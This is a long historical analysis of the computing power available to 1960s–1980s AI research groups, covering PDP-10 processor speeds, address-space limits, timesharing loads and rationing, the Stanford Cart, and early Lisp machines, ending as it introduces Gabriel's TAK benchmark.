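The KA10 was the standard AI processor for most of the 1970s. *DECsystem 10*, a 1976 report by the computer-information publisher Datapro, dates the systems that used it to 1967 and still includes them in Digital's range. In his 1978 essay, Moravec assumed that a KA10 executed roughly one instruction per microsecond, or 1 MIPS. But a single memory cycle took one microsecond, and adding a number from memory took 2.1 microseconds, or just under half a million additions a second. The KA10's speed is given as 0.655 MIPS in Moravec's list and 0.20 on the VAX scale in McCallum's table. "Just under 1 MIPS" is too high on all of these measures, by about half on Moravec's own list and nearly fivefold on McCallum's ratings.

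The KI10 was a faster version of the same design. Digital introduced it on 8 September 1971, according to the 1971 edition of *DECsystem 10*, and deliveries followed in 1972. It had a better adder and could start fetching the next instruction before finishing the current one. This overlap makes the time for a single addition a less informative measure of speed from the KI10 onwards. Lias's ratings put the KI10 at three times the speed of the KA10, or 0.6 on the VAX scale.

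The KL10 followed in 1975. Its published ratings range from 1.0 to 1.5 on the VAX scale. Moravec rates it at 1.5 MIPS in the text of his 1998 paper, but at 2.3 in his list.

The sources agree more closely on how much faster the KL10 was than the KA10. The ratio is 3.5 in Moravec's list, 5.0 in Lias's ratings, and four or five in Moravec's chart in the 1978 essay. It is more than seven in McCallum's combined column, but that column takes the two machines' ratings from different scales.

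Moravec's text and his list therefore give quite different curves. In the text, the 704, PDP-1 and PDP-6 all provide a good fraction of a MIPS, the PDP-10 slightly less than one, and the KL10 one and a half. By those figures, AI's machines became perhaps four times as fast in twenty years. In the list, they go from 0.054 MIPS to 2.3, a factor of 43. Most of the difference arises because Moravec rounds up the early machines' speeds in the text, and the rest because he uses the lower of two figures for the KL10 there. Rounding suits a popular paper, but the list is better evidence because he calculated its figures for these machines with one formula.

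### How flat the curve was

Whether AI's machines stayed at about the same speed from 1960 depends heavily on which machine represents 1960. The 7090 was only months old that year, and MIT was still using a 709 when it first demonstrated CTSS in November 1961. McCallum gives the 709 the same addition time as the 704, 24 microseconds. A KL10 was 40 to 60 times as fast as a 704 or 709. The lower figure comes from Moravec's list, and the higher one combines the addition times up to the KA10 with Lias's figure of a fivefold increase from the KA10 to the KL10.

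Measured from the 7090, the usual large machine for AI by about 1962, the rise is much smaller, at sevenfold by Moravec's list and about tenfold by addition times and Lias. Even sevenfold is more than the likely error in comparing two ratings, so speeds were still rising until the KL10 arrived. Most of the overall gain came in two steps. Additions became more than five times as fast between the 709 and the 7090, and the KL10 brought another increase of about three and a half to five times.

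Speed did stay roughly flat between these steps. A KA10 was about twice as fast as a 7090 and may have been no faster than a 7094. A group that moved from the 7094 to a PDP-6 in the mid-1960s got a slower processor, but it controlled its own computer and could connect a robot to it. A laboratory could then keep the same KA10 for eight years or more. Machine speed at the leading groups therefore stayed between about a quarter and two-thirds of a MIPS from 1962 to 1975. This covers thirteen of the thirty years that Moravec claims, at a lower speed than he gives.

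Groups moved from the KA10 to faster machines at different times. Some moved to a KI10 in the early 1970s, and the MACSYMA group at MIT was among those with a KL10. MIT's AI Laboratory still ran its main timesharing service on a KA10 at the end of the decade. Moravec wrote in 1978 that the KA10 had been the standard "until very recently". His account of the 1970s is accurate, apart from the exact MIPS figure, for someone at the AI Laboratory who stayed with the shared machine.

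These are all machine speeds, and ten or more people might be using a PDP-10 at once.

### Two accounts of the money in the 1960s

*Power and Presence*, a chapter that Moravec (1998) posted as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, describes "$10,000,000 supercomputers" in the mid-1960s. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 1998 paper, which lists PDP-1s and PDP-6s at "a few million dollars".

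Inflation explains part of the difference. Moravec's list includes prices in 1997 dollars, with the 704 at $10.3 million and the 7090 at $14.2 million. The KA10 and KL10 cost $2.2 million and $1.3 million, close to the "$1,000,000 machines" that the chapter assigns to the 1970s. The chapter's prices therefore make sense as 1997 dollars. The paper's "few million" does not fit even in 1997 dollars, because the PDP-1 cost $0.7 million and the PDP-6 $1.4 million.

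The rest of the difference comes from which machines Moravec had in mind. In the mid-1960s, MIT used both an IBM 7094, for CTSS, and a PDP-6, in the AI group. When Hanson asked him why AI had not used faster computers, Moravec replied that the field "never had enough money to afford a supercomputer". This is compatible with the chapter if we distinguish owning a machine from having access to one. AI groups didn't own the IBM mainframes, but their members could run programs on them.

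The PDP-6 fits Moravec's explanation for the plateau very well. It was about as fast as a 7090 and cost about a tenth as much, even before adjusting for inflation. The AI groups that bought PDP-6s therefore took nearly all of the gain in computing per dollar as a lower price rather than more speed.

### The distance from the fastest machines

In the late 1950s, a researcher with an IBM 704 had one of the most powerful computers on sale. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* compares AI's computers of the early 1960s with those used by weapons physicists. It says the weapons laboratories then "upgraded repeatedly to new supercomputers" while AI did not. Moravec's list shows the size of the resulting gap.

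| Years | AI machine | One of the fastest machines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–61 | IBM 7090, 0.33 MIPS | Atlas, 1.4 MIPS | 4 |
| 1964 | PDP-6, 0.17 MIPS | CDC 6600, 8.8 MIPS | 52 |
| 1968–69 | KA10, 0.66 MIPS | CDC 7600, 25.7 MIPS | 39 |
| 1975–76 | KL10, 2.3 MIPS | Cray-1, 150 MIPS | 65 |

With the PDP-6's speed corrected to 0.33 MIPS, the fastest scientific computer of 1964 was 27 times as fast as the PDP-6. Moravec said in 1978 that the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as a KA10, which is between the ratios for the CDC 7600 (39) and the Cray-1 (about 230). McCallum's figures instead give a ratio of 71 for the 7600 to the KA10, and 58 for the Cray-1 to the KL10.

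AI therefore lost most of its ground between about 1961 and 1964, partly because laboratories switched to cheaper machines and partly because the CDC 6600 was a huge advance. After that, the gap returned to between 30 and 70 times whenever Digital brought out a new processor. From 1964 to 1976 the fastest computers improved about 17-fold, from the 6600 to the Cray-1, while AI's improved between 7-fold and 14-fold, from the PDP-6 to the KL10. A laboratory that kept using a KA10 fell much further behind. The Cray-1's rating also overstates its advantage for AI work, because it was fastest on long rows of numbers, which Lisp programs rarely contain.

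AI groups probably could not have avoided this by buying one supercomputer together. In Moravec's list a 6600 costs $5 million, about as much as seventeen PDP-6s. Digital sold only 23 PDP-6s, and the owners in *DEC PDP-6 Serial numbers*, a list of known machines, include Yale, the University of Heidelberg, a nuclear physics laboratory at Oxford and the US National Institutes of Health. Only a few went to AI groups, so the money spent on those would not have bought a 6600.

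### The PDP-10's limit of 256K words

Processors got faster between the PDP-6 in 1964 and the KL10 in 1975, but the address space, the amount of memory one program can refer to, stayed at 256K words.

The instruction format set the limit. Each instruction filled one 36-bit word. Nine bits gave the operation, nine more selected registers (the processor's own small, fast stores) and specified how to compute the address, and the remaining 18 held the memory address. Eighteen bits can distinguish 2^18, or 262,144, locations, eight times the 32K words of a 7090. Bell and colleagues write that they had seen earlier Digital and IBM machines run out of addresses and wanted to avoid the same problem. The larger address space must have looked ample for a computer that customers often bought with 16K or 32K words.

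This format suited Lisp. A Lisp program keeps most of its data in pairs of addresses called cells. A list of three items has three cells, each holding the address of one item and the address of the next cell. Two 18-bit addresses fit exactly into a 36-bit word, so a cell took one word, and the PDP-10 had instructions that could read or change either half directly. The designers wanted the machine to run Lisp well, and this is one reason it became the usual computer for AI.

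The same packing made the limit hard to remove. Even a 19-bit address would not fit in half a word, so each cell would need two words and every Lisp system would have to change.

A faster processor could not help a program that needed more memory. Suppose a Lisp system and a large compiled program take up 156K words, leaving 100K words, or 102,400 cells, for data. If the program creates 2,000 cells a second on a KA10 that it has to keep, it runs out of memory after 51 seconds. On a KL10 five times as fast, it runs out after about 10 seconds. Lisp's garbage collection reclaims cells that the program has stopped using, but not those it still needs. As memory fills up, garbage collection runs more often and frees less space each time, so the program slows down before it stops.

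Buying more memory did not solve the problem either. The KI10 could have 4,096K words attached, but each program could address only 256K. The extra memory let more users' programs stay in memory at once, which made the shared machine run better. Programmers could keep part of their data on disk and bring it in when needed, but this meant extra work and long waits.

Later versions of the KL10 could give one program up to 32 sections of 256K words each. Existing programs needed changes to use more than one section, and a complete address no longer fit in half a word.

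Memory also limited vision programs. Moravec recalled in 2004 that his early work on stereo vision needed "enormously more memory" as well as more speed. His 1978 essay bases its estimate for human vision on pictures with a million points. At 9 bits a point, four points fit in a PDP-10 word, so one such picture would have filled 95 percent of the address space.

Moravec's MIPS figures barely reflect memory size, which enters his formula only as a logarithm. Doubling a PDP-10's memory raises its rating by less than 2 percent. A laboratory could replace its KA10 with a KL10, gain several times the speed, and still be unable to run a program that needed 300K words. MACSYMA grew to the address-space limit during the 1970s, and the need for more address space was one reason MIT began building its own Lisp computers.

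## How much of a shared PDP-10 one researcher got

A researcher on a shared PDP-10 got its full speed only when nobody else was running anything. If L programs want the processor at once, each gets

share = s ÷ L

where s is the machine speed. L is the load average, the average number of programs that are either running or ready to run. Thomas (1973), in *TENEX Load Averages for July 1973*, explains that at a load average of 10, one program is running at any moment and nine are waiting. A job that needs one minute of CPU time then takes ten minutes by the clock.

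A load average measured before a researcher starts a program does not include that program. If the load is 4, starting the program raises it to 5, and the researcher gets a fifth of the processor. On a machine with two processors the share is 2s ÷ L, but never more than s, because an ordinary program can use only one processor at a time.

The best records of load come from SUMEX-AIM, a PDP-10 at Stanford's medical school that the National Institutes of Health funded to serve AI projects in medicine and biology across the United States. The staff tested the formula on this machine, which then had a single KI10 processor, by measuring how long various programs took by the clock to get one minute of CPU time. For small programs, the time rose in proportion to the load, as the formula predicts (SUMEX 1976).

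Large programs did worse than the formula predicts. Even at low load, they lost time while the system moved parts of them between memory and a drum. Above a load of 3 or 4, they also began to compete for memory. The machine had 512 pages of 512 words each, and about 380 of those pages were free for users. One large program could occupy 150 pages, so two or three filled the memory. Any others that were ready to run had to wait on the drum and got no processor time until the system moved them into memory. Many AI programs were large Lisp programs, so s ÷ L somewhat overstates how much of the machine they got.

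### Logged in and ready to run

The load average is much smaller than the number of people using a machine. Someone at a terminal spends most of the time typing, reading or thinking, and even a running program often has to wait for a disk. SUMEX recorded both numbers every 20 minutes in the spring of 1975. On Monday 19 May, the number of jobs logged in peaked at about 31 and the load average at 7.7. For the average weekday in April, the peaks were about 20 and 3.7. At the busiest times, four or five jobs were logged in for each one using or waiting for the processor. Dividing the machine's speed by the number of people logged in would therefore make each share look four or five times too small.

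Converting shares into MIPS requires processor speeds on the same scale. The figures below use Lias's ratings of 0.2 MIPS for the KA10, 0.6 for the KI10 and 1.0 for the KL10. Using the highest ratings for the KA10 and KL10 would make the shares of those two machines two or three times larger.

Thomas, who worked at BBN, published the load on two of the main timesharing machines on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. One belonged to BBN and the other to the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in southern California. Both were PDP-10s running TENEX, a timesharing system that BBN wrote. The shares in the table assume that both had KA10 processors.

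| Machine | Time | Load average | Share of one processor | Share in MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBN | July 1973, weekdays, 1–2 pm | 9.5 | 11% | 0.02 |
| ISI | July 1973, weekdays, 1–2 pm | 7.3 | 14% | 0.03 |
| SUMEX-AIM, one KI10 | April 1975, weekday peak | 3.7 | 27% | 0.16 |
| SUMEX-AIM, one KI10 | 19 May 1975, peak | 7.7 | 13% | 0.08 |
| SUMEX-AIM, two KI10s | April 1980, weekday peak | 5.2 | 38% | 0.23 |

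Times for BBN and ISI are Eastern, and the load on both machines followed the East Coast working day. It rose from about 7 am, peaked sharply after lunch and fell through the late afternoon. BBN's load recovered to about 3 between 9 and 10 pm, when some people came back after dinner. From about 1 to 7 am both machines had a load below 1, so anyone working then had most of a processor.

In 1976 Moravec estimated that timesharing cut a PDP-10's power about tenfold for each user. That fits the early afternoon at BBN, but it is too pessimistic for most other hours and for SUMEX-AIM, where only brief surges could reach that level. The SUMEX staff wrote in 1975 that on busy afternoons the load over a minute or two often approached 10 or more.

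These are peak hours, and a daily average is harder to interpret. On 19 May 1975 the load averaged 2.4, which might suggest that programs got 42 percent of the processor. But the quiet hours pull down the average load, and few programs were running then to benefit. A better method is to divide the processor time that programs used by the total time they spent ready to run. Programs used 56 percent of the processor's time that day, so the calculation is

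0.56 ÷ 2.4 = 0.23

A typical program that was ready to run got 23 percent of the processor, or about 0.14 MIPS on a KI10. A minute of CPU time therefore took a little over four minutes of real time.

### Why a second processor did not settle it

By 1976 new projects had pushed the load on SUMEX-AIM "beyond productive limits", especially in working hours. The staff found the machine too slow to work on above a load of 4 or 5, when each program got about 0.12 to 0.15 MIPS. Jobs that took several minutes at low load began to take tens of minutes, which made it hard to work with a program interactively.

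The staff wanted to replace the KI10 with a KL10, but Digital would sell the KL10 only as a complete system, with new disks and tape drives, at a net cost of more than $500,000. The staff bought a second KI10 instead, and it went into service in June 1976.

Users soon took up the new capacity. SUMEX-AIM (1978) reports that the machine delivered more CPU hours to more jobs but became overloaded again, and that each processor spent much more time on overhead. The two processors shared one memory, so programs moved in and out of it more often. In 1977 the staff doubled the memory to recover some of the lost time. According to SUMEX-AIM's *Community Growth and Project Synopses*, part of the annual report for 1979–80, the daily peak load stayed between about 5.5 and 6 from late 1976 onwards. At that load, the two processors gave each program about 0.2 MIPS before overhead.

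The staff called this a "self-limiting saturation effect". When the machine was fast enough to be pleasant, people started more work on it, and when it became too slow, some gave up or came back later. The share at busy times therefore settled near the lowest users would tolerate. Doubling the processors raised that share by perhaps half, and most of the benefit went to additional users. Overload controls the staff introduced in early 1978 also held the peak down.

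How much of a PDP-10 each researcher got depended partly on how many people the laboratory chose to admit. By admitting fewer, it could have given each person several times as much of the same machine. SUMEX-AIM instead aimed to give as many medical projects as possible a machine on which to try AI, and it had grown from five projects to fifteen by 1978.

### CPU hours for a whole project

Load averages measure how fast a program ran when it was ready. Accounting records measure how much computing people actually used. The largest user of SUMEX-AIM was DENDRAL, a Stanford project whose programs worked out the structure of molecules from chemical data. Between August 1974 and March 1975 it used an average of 46.38 CPU hours a month. On a KI10 that comes to

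46.38 hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.6 million instructions per second = 100 billion instructions a month

A month has about 730 hours, so DENDRAL had the processor for 6.4 percent of the time. Averaged over the whole month, the project got 0.038 MIPS, shared among all its members. A program running alone on a 1-MIPS machine would do the same work in 28 hours.

The project's members also spent 728.5 hours a month connected to the machine, about as much as one terminal in use around the clock. They were connected for almost sixteen hours for each hour of CPU time they used.

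Five years later, the figures for May 1979 to April 1980 show heavier use.

| Project | CPU hours | Hours connected | Connected hours per CPU hour | Instructions in the year | Average over the year, MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL (molecular structure) | 957 | 10,625 | 11 | 2.1 trillion | 0.065 |
| MYCIN (medical diagnosis) | 633 | 11,595 | 18 | 1.4 trillion | 0.043 |
| SECS (planning chemical syntheses) | 538 | 9,944 | 18 | 1.2 trillion | 0.037 |
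| MOLGEN (planning genetics experiments) | 409 | 9,230 | 23 | 0.9 trillion | 0.028 |
| All use, including system operations | 7,661 | 196,343 | 26 | 16.5 trillion | 0.52 |

DENDRAL's average had risen by about 70 percent since 1974–75. Its connected time equals that of five people each spending 2,000 hours a year at a terminal. Each connected hour used about five and a half minutes of processor time, equivalent to 0.054 MIPS. The share available to a program at the daily peak was about four times that.

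The two figures differ partly because a person reading a screen doesn't need a processor. If that were the only reason, the load average would be the better guide to what researchers could get, and CPU hours would only show what they wanted. But the load also discouraged use, so CPU hours understate what researchers would have used on a faster or less busy machine. SUMEX-AIM (1979) says that poor response deterred doctors and other outside specialists from trying the programs, including MYCIN. These people could not rearrange their days around the computer, and the work they gave up on does not appear in any account.

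The machine was full every afternoon but had plenty of spare time at other hours. Users and the system's own operations together used 7,661 CPU hours, less than half of what two processors could have delivered in a year. Downtime, about 6 percent of the year, and overhead outside these accounts explain only part of the gap.

### Rationing at the Stanford AI Laboratory

The Stanford AI Laboratory, where Moravec worked, had its own PDP-10, separate from SUMEX-AIM. In the *Monitor Command Manual*, Harvey (1973) tells new users it is "just about the most heavily used computer we know of". It served about 60 terminals, and good service was hard to get on weekday afternoons. Harvey asks people not to play the computer game Spacewar during the day. The computer logged its load average but kept the figures for only a month, according to a note on the program that plotted them (Stanford AI Lab, 1977).

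The laboratory's rationing rules give some idea of each researcher's share. *Another Computer Reservation Procedure* (Earnest, 1970) describes a scheduler that tried to give good service first to anyone editing text or doing similar interactive work, and then to people who had reserved a percentage of the processor. Everyone else was a "scavenger" and got part of what was left, "which may be pitifully little".

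Users paid for reservations in an invented currency called bams. The price was the percentage reserved, multiplied by the number of hours and by an hourly rate. On weekdays the rate was 3 in the afternoon, 2 in the morning and evening, and 1 between midnight and 9 am. A full-time researcher had 200 bams, and got them back for new reservations after using the time. For three hours on a weekday afternoon, the most that researcher could reserve was

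200 ÷ (3 hours × 3) = 22 percent

which the rules rounded down to 20. The same three hours after midnight cost a third as much, so the limit was 65 percent. Because the system would promise no more than 80 percent of the processor in total, four people reserving 20 percent each would fill an afternoon.

Large programs got less processor time than their owners had reserved, because the scheduler subtracted one percentage point for every 5K words of memory a program occupied. With the 20 percent afternoon reservation, a program of 50K words got 10 percent of the processor, or about 0.02 MIPS on a KA10. With the 65 percent night reservation, it got 55 percent, or 0.11 MIPS. A program of 100K words would have had no guaranteed processor time in the afternoon.

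The limits were slightly looser than they look, because people could also use time that others had not claimed. Stanford AI Lab's *Automatic Service Level Reservation* (1979), a guide to the program that later replaced the paper sign-up sheet, says that unclaimed shares went to whoever asked first, but the system could take such a share back without notice if the person who had reserved it logged in. The guide was probably several years old by 1979, since its commands accept years as early as 1971.

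### The Stanford Cart

Moravec's doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), shows what these shares meant for a robot. The Stanford Cart, a vehicle the size of a card table, carried a television camera and sent its pictures by radio to the laboratory's computer, which did all the processing and radioed back motor commands.

The cart moved in lurches of about 0.75 metres. At each stop, the camera slid along a track half a metre long and took nine pictures. The program picked about 30 distinctive spots in the middle picture and looked for them in the other eight. A nearby object shifts more from picture to picture than a distant one, so the program could calculate how far away each spot was. It compared these positions with those from the previous stop to estimate how far the cart had really moved. Then it planned a path around the obstacles and drove the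 next lurch.

One such step took 10 to 15 minutes on a lightly loaded KL10, so the cart covered 3 to 5 metres an hour. At 4 metres an hour, each metre took 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, and

900 seconds × 1 million instructions per second = 900 million instructions per metre

A billion instructions per metre is a reasonable rough estimate, but it could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Using Moravec's highest rating of the KL10 would raise it to about 2 billion. The innermost loop of the picture-matching program ran three simple PDP-10 instructions in about a microsecond, so a literal count could be closer to 3 billion.

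The errors in the other direction come from using clock time. About a third of the program's running time went to getting usable pictures from a poor digitizer, the device that turned the television signal into numbers. If the processor was mostly waiting during that third, and one other program took half of the remaining time, the figure falls to 300 million. Moravec's timings suggest the matching was quick. Finding one spot in one picture took about 50 milliseconds, so finding 30 spots in eight pictures took 12 seconds.

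The cart therefore needed more than a faster processor. Moravec estimated that a modern digitizer, a special processor for arrays of numbers, more address space and tidier code would together make the program about five times faster.

The cart also shows how a researcher used up a gain in machine speed. An earlier program of Moravec's, which steered the cart along a road by tracking points on the horizon, took at most 15 seconds per step on the KA10. The KL10 went online in 1976, according to Saildart, an archive of the laboratory's files. It was 3.5 to 5 times as fast as the KA10, yet the obstacle-avoiding program took at least 40 times as long per step. Moravec had moved to a problem that needed well over a hundred times as much computing, and most of the increase came from longer running times rather than the faster processor.

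There was a limit to how long Moravec could wait. An interesting obstacle course was at least 15 metres long and took the cart three to five hours. During the laboratory's last weeks in its old building in 1979, the KL10 was quiet enough only on some nights, between 2 and 6 am, and on some weekend mornings. At 4 metres an hour, the cart could cover 16 metres in four hours, barely enough for one course. At a load average of 6, 15 metres would have taken more than 22 hours, but the battery for the cart's video system lasted five at most. He had to abandon one otherwise successful run just before the cart reached a gap between obstacles, because the battery was fading and other people were starting to use the computer.

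In the final week he completed three full runs of about 20 metres, two indoors and one outdoors. The outdoor run went badly, partly because the program was so slow that shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops. The program tended to track the shadows' sharp edges as if they were fixed objects, and longer waits between stops would have made the problem worse.

### Nights and weekends

Researchers whose work could wait got much more computing power from a shared machine than they would have in the afternoon. The former member of the MACSYMA group who commented on Shape of Code says that the group's KL10 made "a nice personal computer" outside working hours, when he had it to himself.

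The difference this made to the largest run is easy to calculate for a KL10 rated at 1 MIPS.

| Time on the machine | Load average | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One 8-hour working day | 5 | 5.8 billion |
| 2 to 6 am | 1 | 14 billion |
| One 12-hour night | 1 | 43 billion |
| One 60-hour weekend | 1 | 216 billion |

A researcher's program ran five times as fast alone on the machine as it did when sharing it during the day at a load of 5. A weekend also has far more usable hours than a working day, so a weekend alone on the machine provided as much computing as 37 working days of continuous running at that load. This was about as much as the whole DENDRAL project used on SUMEX-AIM in two months of 1974–75. A five-hour run of the cart took at most about 18 billion instructions.

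One man's recollection of one machine can't show how many people had this privilege, and other records suggest that quiet hours were scarce on popular machines. Moravec's four-hour window was much shorter than a whole night. At SUMEX-AIM the staff encouraged people to move their work to the evening, and many did. Large jobs moved because they could not compete during the day. On the evening of 19 May 1975 the load was still 3 or 4, mostly from Lisp programs, and the processor was 96 percent busy. A researcher who came in at 9 pm would have raised the load to 4 or 5 and had a quarter or a fifth of a KI10. Getting most of it would have meant staying until well after midnight.

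Interruptions also limited the length of a run. In the year to April 1980, the staff of SUMEX-AIM had to reload the system 130 times, about once every three days. A single crash sometimes led to several reloads, so the typical stretch without a failure was longer than three days. The staff also took the machine down for 20 to 40 hours in most months for scheduled work. A weekend run had a reasonable chance of finishing, but a run of several weeks was realistic only if the program saved its progress and could resume after a stop.

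Machine speed is therefore a fair measure of the computing power a determined researcher could use for one long computation, provided the group was small or the hour late enough. For writing and testing programs in the afternoon, it overstates what the same person had by a factor of about three to ten. Most programming consists of many short trials, each depending on the result of the last, so saving them for the weekend would slow the work more than the afternoon load did. Demonstrations to doctors also had to happen during the day.

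By 1979 the SUMEX staff had stopped looking for ways to enlarge the central machine. They proposed to buy a DEC 2020, a small relative of the PDP-10 that was a little over half as fast as one KI10 and could support up to three active Lisp users. Smaller machines would be easier to add one at a time and to reserve for demonstrations. The staff also recognised that computing power spread over many small machines would be hard to combine for a single demanding job.

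## Lisp machines and the first personal workstations, 1978 to 1986

By 1979, when the SUMEX staff stopped trying to enlarge their central machine, MIT's AI Laboratory and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center already had single-user computers. MIT's was a Lisp machine, with hardware designed to run Lisp. Other AI groups adopted single-user computers in the early 1980s, although many of these had slower processors than a KL10. The groups had good reasons to accept slower processors, mostly related to waiting times and memory.

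### Why MIT wanted a machine for each person

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, listed nineteen goals for the machine in *The LISP Machine* (Greenblatt, 1974). The first was to run programs as large as several million PDP-10 words, at least ten times what a PDP-10 program could address. The second was to serve a single user, so that the computer would run as fast at 3 pm as at 3 am. Greenblatt hoped to build each system for about $70,000. He wanted hardware that handled Lisp's data types efficiently, but the list contains no target for processor speed.

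Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues explain in *LISP Machine Progress Report* (1977) why timesharing no longer suited them. A timesharing system saves memory by moving a program out to disk while its user is thinking and bringing it back when the user types. This works for small programs, but the new Lisp programs were very large and responded to their users every few seconds, so the system could not move them in and out fast enough. Bringing back a program with 150 pages in use would take almost four seconds if the disk took 25 milliseconds to reach each page. On a personal machine, the program stays in memory while its user thinks.

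The Lisp machine also removed the PDP-10's limit of 256K words per program. Its 24-bit addresses covered 16.8 million words, 64 times as many. The gain in list cells was smaller, because a cell fit in one word on the PDP-10 but ordinarily took two on the Lisp machine. To recover the difference, the designers used two spare bits in each word to mark lists whose items were stored next to each other in memory. The processor could then find the next item without a stored address, so a list of a hundred items took a hundred words instead of two hundred.

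The MIT group tried two large programs on the prototype. LUNAR, which answered questions in English from a database, ran about three times as fast as on a KA10. MACSYMA ran at the same speed as on a KA10, although the group had not yet tuned all of it. Neither program fit in a PDP-10's address space, but the Lisp machine could hold both at once.

These comparisons use elapsed time on the Lisp machine but CPU time on the KA10, so they leave out the delay from sharing the KA10 with other users. The prototype's processor was at most three times as fast as the KA10's, but a user who moved to it from a KA10 with a load average of 5 would have waited a fifth as long for an answer from MACSYMA and a fifteenth as long for one from LUNAR.

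The group then redesigned the machine as the CADR, which came into regular use at MIT around 1978. Fahlman (1980), in *Computing Facilities*, puts its speed on Lisp programs between those of a KA10 and a KL10, each serving a single user.

Some of that speed came from hardware for checking data types. On an ordinary computer, a program must test the types of two Lisp values and choose the right routine before adding them, because either value might be a whole number, a fraction or something that is not a number at all. Lisp machines stored a few bits with every value to record its type. The Symbolics 3600, a later commercial design, examined those bits during the addition, so full type checking required no extra instructions. If both values were small whole numbers, the processor kept the result. Otherwise, it switched to a slower routine.

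### What a laboratory could buy

Fahlman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, wrote his survey for groups setting up or replacing their computers. He advised a new centre to plan on $50,000 to $70,000 of computing equipment per researcher. He called the PDP-10's address space "woefully inadequate" and said it had seriously impeded recent progress in AI. He also thought that packing too many people onto a shared machine was a false economy. As an example of an irritating crash, he described one that destroyed an hour of CPU time and eight hours of the researcher's time, the ratio a load average of 8 would produce.

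But he could not yet recommend a personal machine, because nobody had delivered one adequate for serious AI work. Two companies were about to sell MIT's design. LISP Machine, Inc. (LMI) planned to offer the CADR unchanged for about $80,000 and asked for part of the money in advance. Symbolics, which had hired most of MIT's Lisp machine group, expected to charge about $150,000 for its first model, the LM-2. It eventually built about a hundred, and later accounts give the price as $70,000. Symbolics planned a second model for 1982 at around $80,000. This was probably the machine that became the 3600, which arrived about a year late.

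Xerox did not then intend to sell its fast Dorado and had not decided whether to sell the slower, cheaper Dolphin. It later sold both. Fahlman considered the Dolphin close to the lower limit of usefulness for AI, fine for many purposes but not for programs that needed a lot of computing.

| Machine | In use by | Price | Main memory, MB | Address space, MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-10, KL10 (shared) | 1975 | $500,000–900,000 | 5 | 1.1 |
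| VAX-11/780 (shared) | 1978 | $100,000 | 6 | 4,096 |
| CADR | 1978 | $80,000 | 1–16 | 64 |
| Xerox Dolphin | 1980 | – | 1.8 | 8 |
| Xerox Dorado | 1980 | – | 2 | 32 |
| Symbolics LM-2 | 1981 | $70,000–150,000 | 1–16 | 64 |
| Symbolics 3600 | January 1983 | about $80,000, planned | 1–34 | 1,150 |
| Sun-2/120 workstation | 1984 | – | 3 | 16 |

A megabyte (MB) is about a million 8-bit bytes, and a PDP-10 word is four and a half bytes. The VAX price is the round figure in Moravec's 1998 paper. Single memory figures describe particular machines from a set of tests, and ranges give the smallest and largest configurations. The 3600's system software alone took up about 5 million words, roughly twenty times what a PDP-10 program could address.

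MIT had built only about a dozen CADRs when Fahlman wrote, and all the makers together had produced perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988. That total was small, but it was large for a field whose laboratories had been used to one or two computers each.

### The VAX as the shared alternative

A group that did not want to wait for personal machines could buy a VAX. Its 32-bit addresses removed the memory limit, and Fahlman expected it to become the next major timesharing machine for computer science, and possibly the last. But in 1980 the only serious Lisp for it, Franz Lisp, still had bugs and was slower than the equivalent Lisp on a comparable PDP-10. Fahlman suggested that a large centre could let people edit and develop programs on a PDP-10 and send the big Lisp jobs to a VAX.

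For robotics and computer vision, he recommended giving one group a whole VAX, with a display attached for pictures, until suitable personal machines arrived. A roboticist might then share the machine with only a handful of colleagues, so each person's share of computing power could rise even though the VAX was no faster than a KL10. Moravec gives a similar account of the early 1980s, in which many groups bought their own VAX.

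### The target of one MIPS for each user

Carnegie Mellon decided to wait for industry to build the hardware. In August 1979, the university sent its *Proposal for a Joint Effort in Personal Scientific Computing* to several computer manufacturers, inviting them to help build SPICE, a set of software for personal machines that would be on sale in large numbers. The department reasoned in its 1979 plan, quoted in the mid-1980s article *The next generation of personal computers*, that the money then buying each user a small slice of a timeshared machine and a crude terminal would, by the mid-1980s, buy a powerful machine with high-resolution graphics.

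People often call this target the "3M" machine, meaning one MIPS, one megabyte of memory and a display of one million pixels. The evidence for these exact figures comes mostly from people's recollections. In *Earliest UNIX Workstations?*, Donner (2023) recalls hearing all three as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon from Raj Reddy, a professor there. Another contributor to the same discussion credits Jim Morris, who had come to Carnegie Mellon from Xerox, with promoting the idea. A third adds a price of a "megapenny", or $10,000.

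Fahlman's survey is better evidence because he was working on SPICE at the time. It describes a personal machine with about a megabyte of memory, a high-resolution display and a speed at least comparable to a KA10's. The memory matches the other description. The speed looks lower than 1 MIPS, since published ratings of the KA10 range from 0.2 to 0.65 MIPS, but Moravec and others considered the KA10 a 1-MIPS machine, so both descriptions may refer to the same speed.

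Carnegie Mellon wanted each researcher to have roughly the computing power that a whole laboratory had shared ten years earlier. Machine speeds therefore stayed near one MIPS in the early 1980s partly by choice. When computing prices fell, the laboratories bought more machines rather than faster ones, as Moravec's "dilution" explanation predicts, and most researchers had reason to be pleased.

SPICE began on the PERQ, a workstation from the Three Rivers Computer Corporation that cost $30,000 to $35,000. In 1980 the PERQ had a quarter of a megabyte of memory, and the display used nearly 100 kilobytes of it. At one bit per pixel, this is about 800,000 pixels, so the display nearly met the target, but the memory was far short. By 1984 a later PERQ had two megabytes of memory and a display of 1,280 by 1,024 pixels, or 1.3 million. Lisp benchmarks from that year show that its speed still fell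 short.

### Gabriel's study and the TAK program

Nobody had good figures for how fast these machines ran Lisp until Richard Gabriel of Stanford collected them between February 1981 and October 1984. He sent benchmark programs to people writing Lisp systems and asked for their timings. Gabriel recounts in *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* that some people accused him of favouritism or industrial espionage, and that one administrator closed his computer account while he was using it.

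The final set had twenty benchmarks. Where possible, Gabriel separately reported processor time, clock time, time spent moving pages between memory and disk, and time spent on garbage collection. He also counted how often each program performed each basic operation. The people who supplied the timings could change their systems after seeing rivals' results, and many did. Some systems became two or three times as fast overall during the study, so the later results partly reflect tuning.

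The first and best-known benchmark was TAK, a very small program that calls itself. It takes three whole numbers:

TAK(x, y, z) = z, if y is not less than x

TAK(x, y, z) = TAK( TAK(x−1, y, z), TAK(y−1, z, x), TAK(z−1, x, y) ), otherwise

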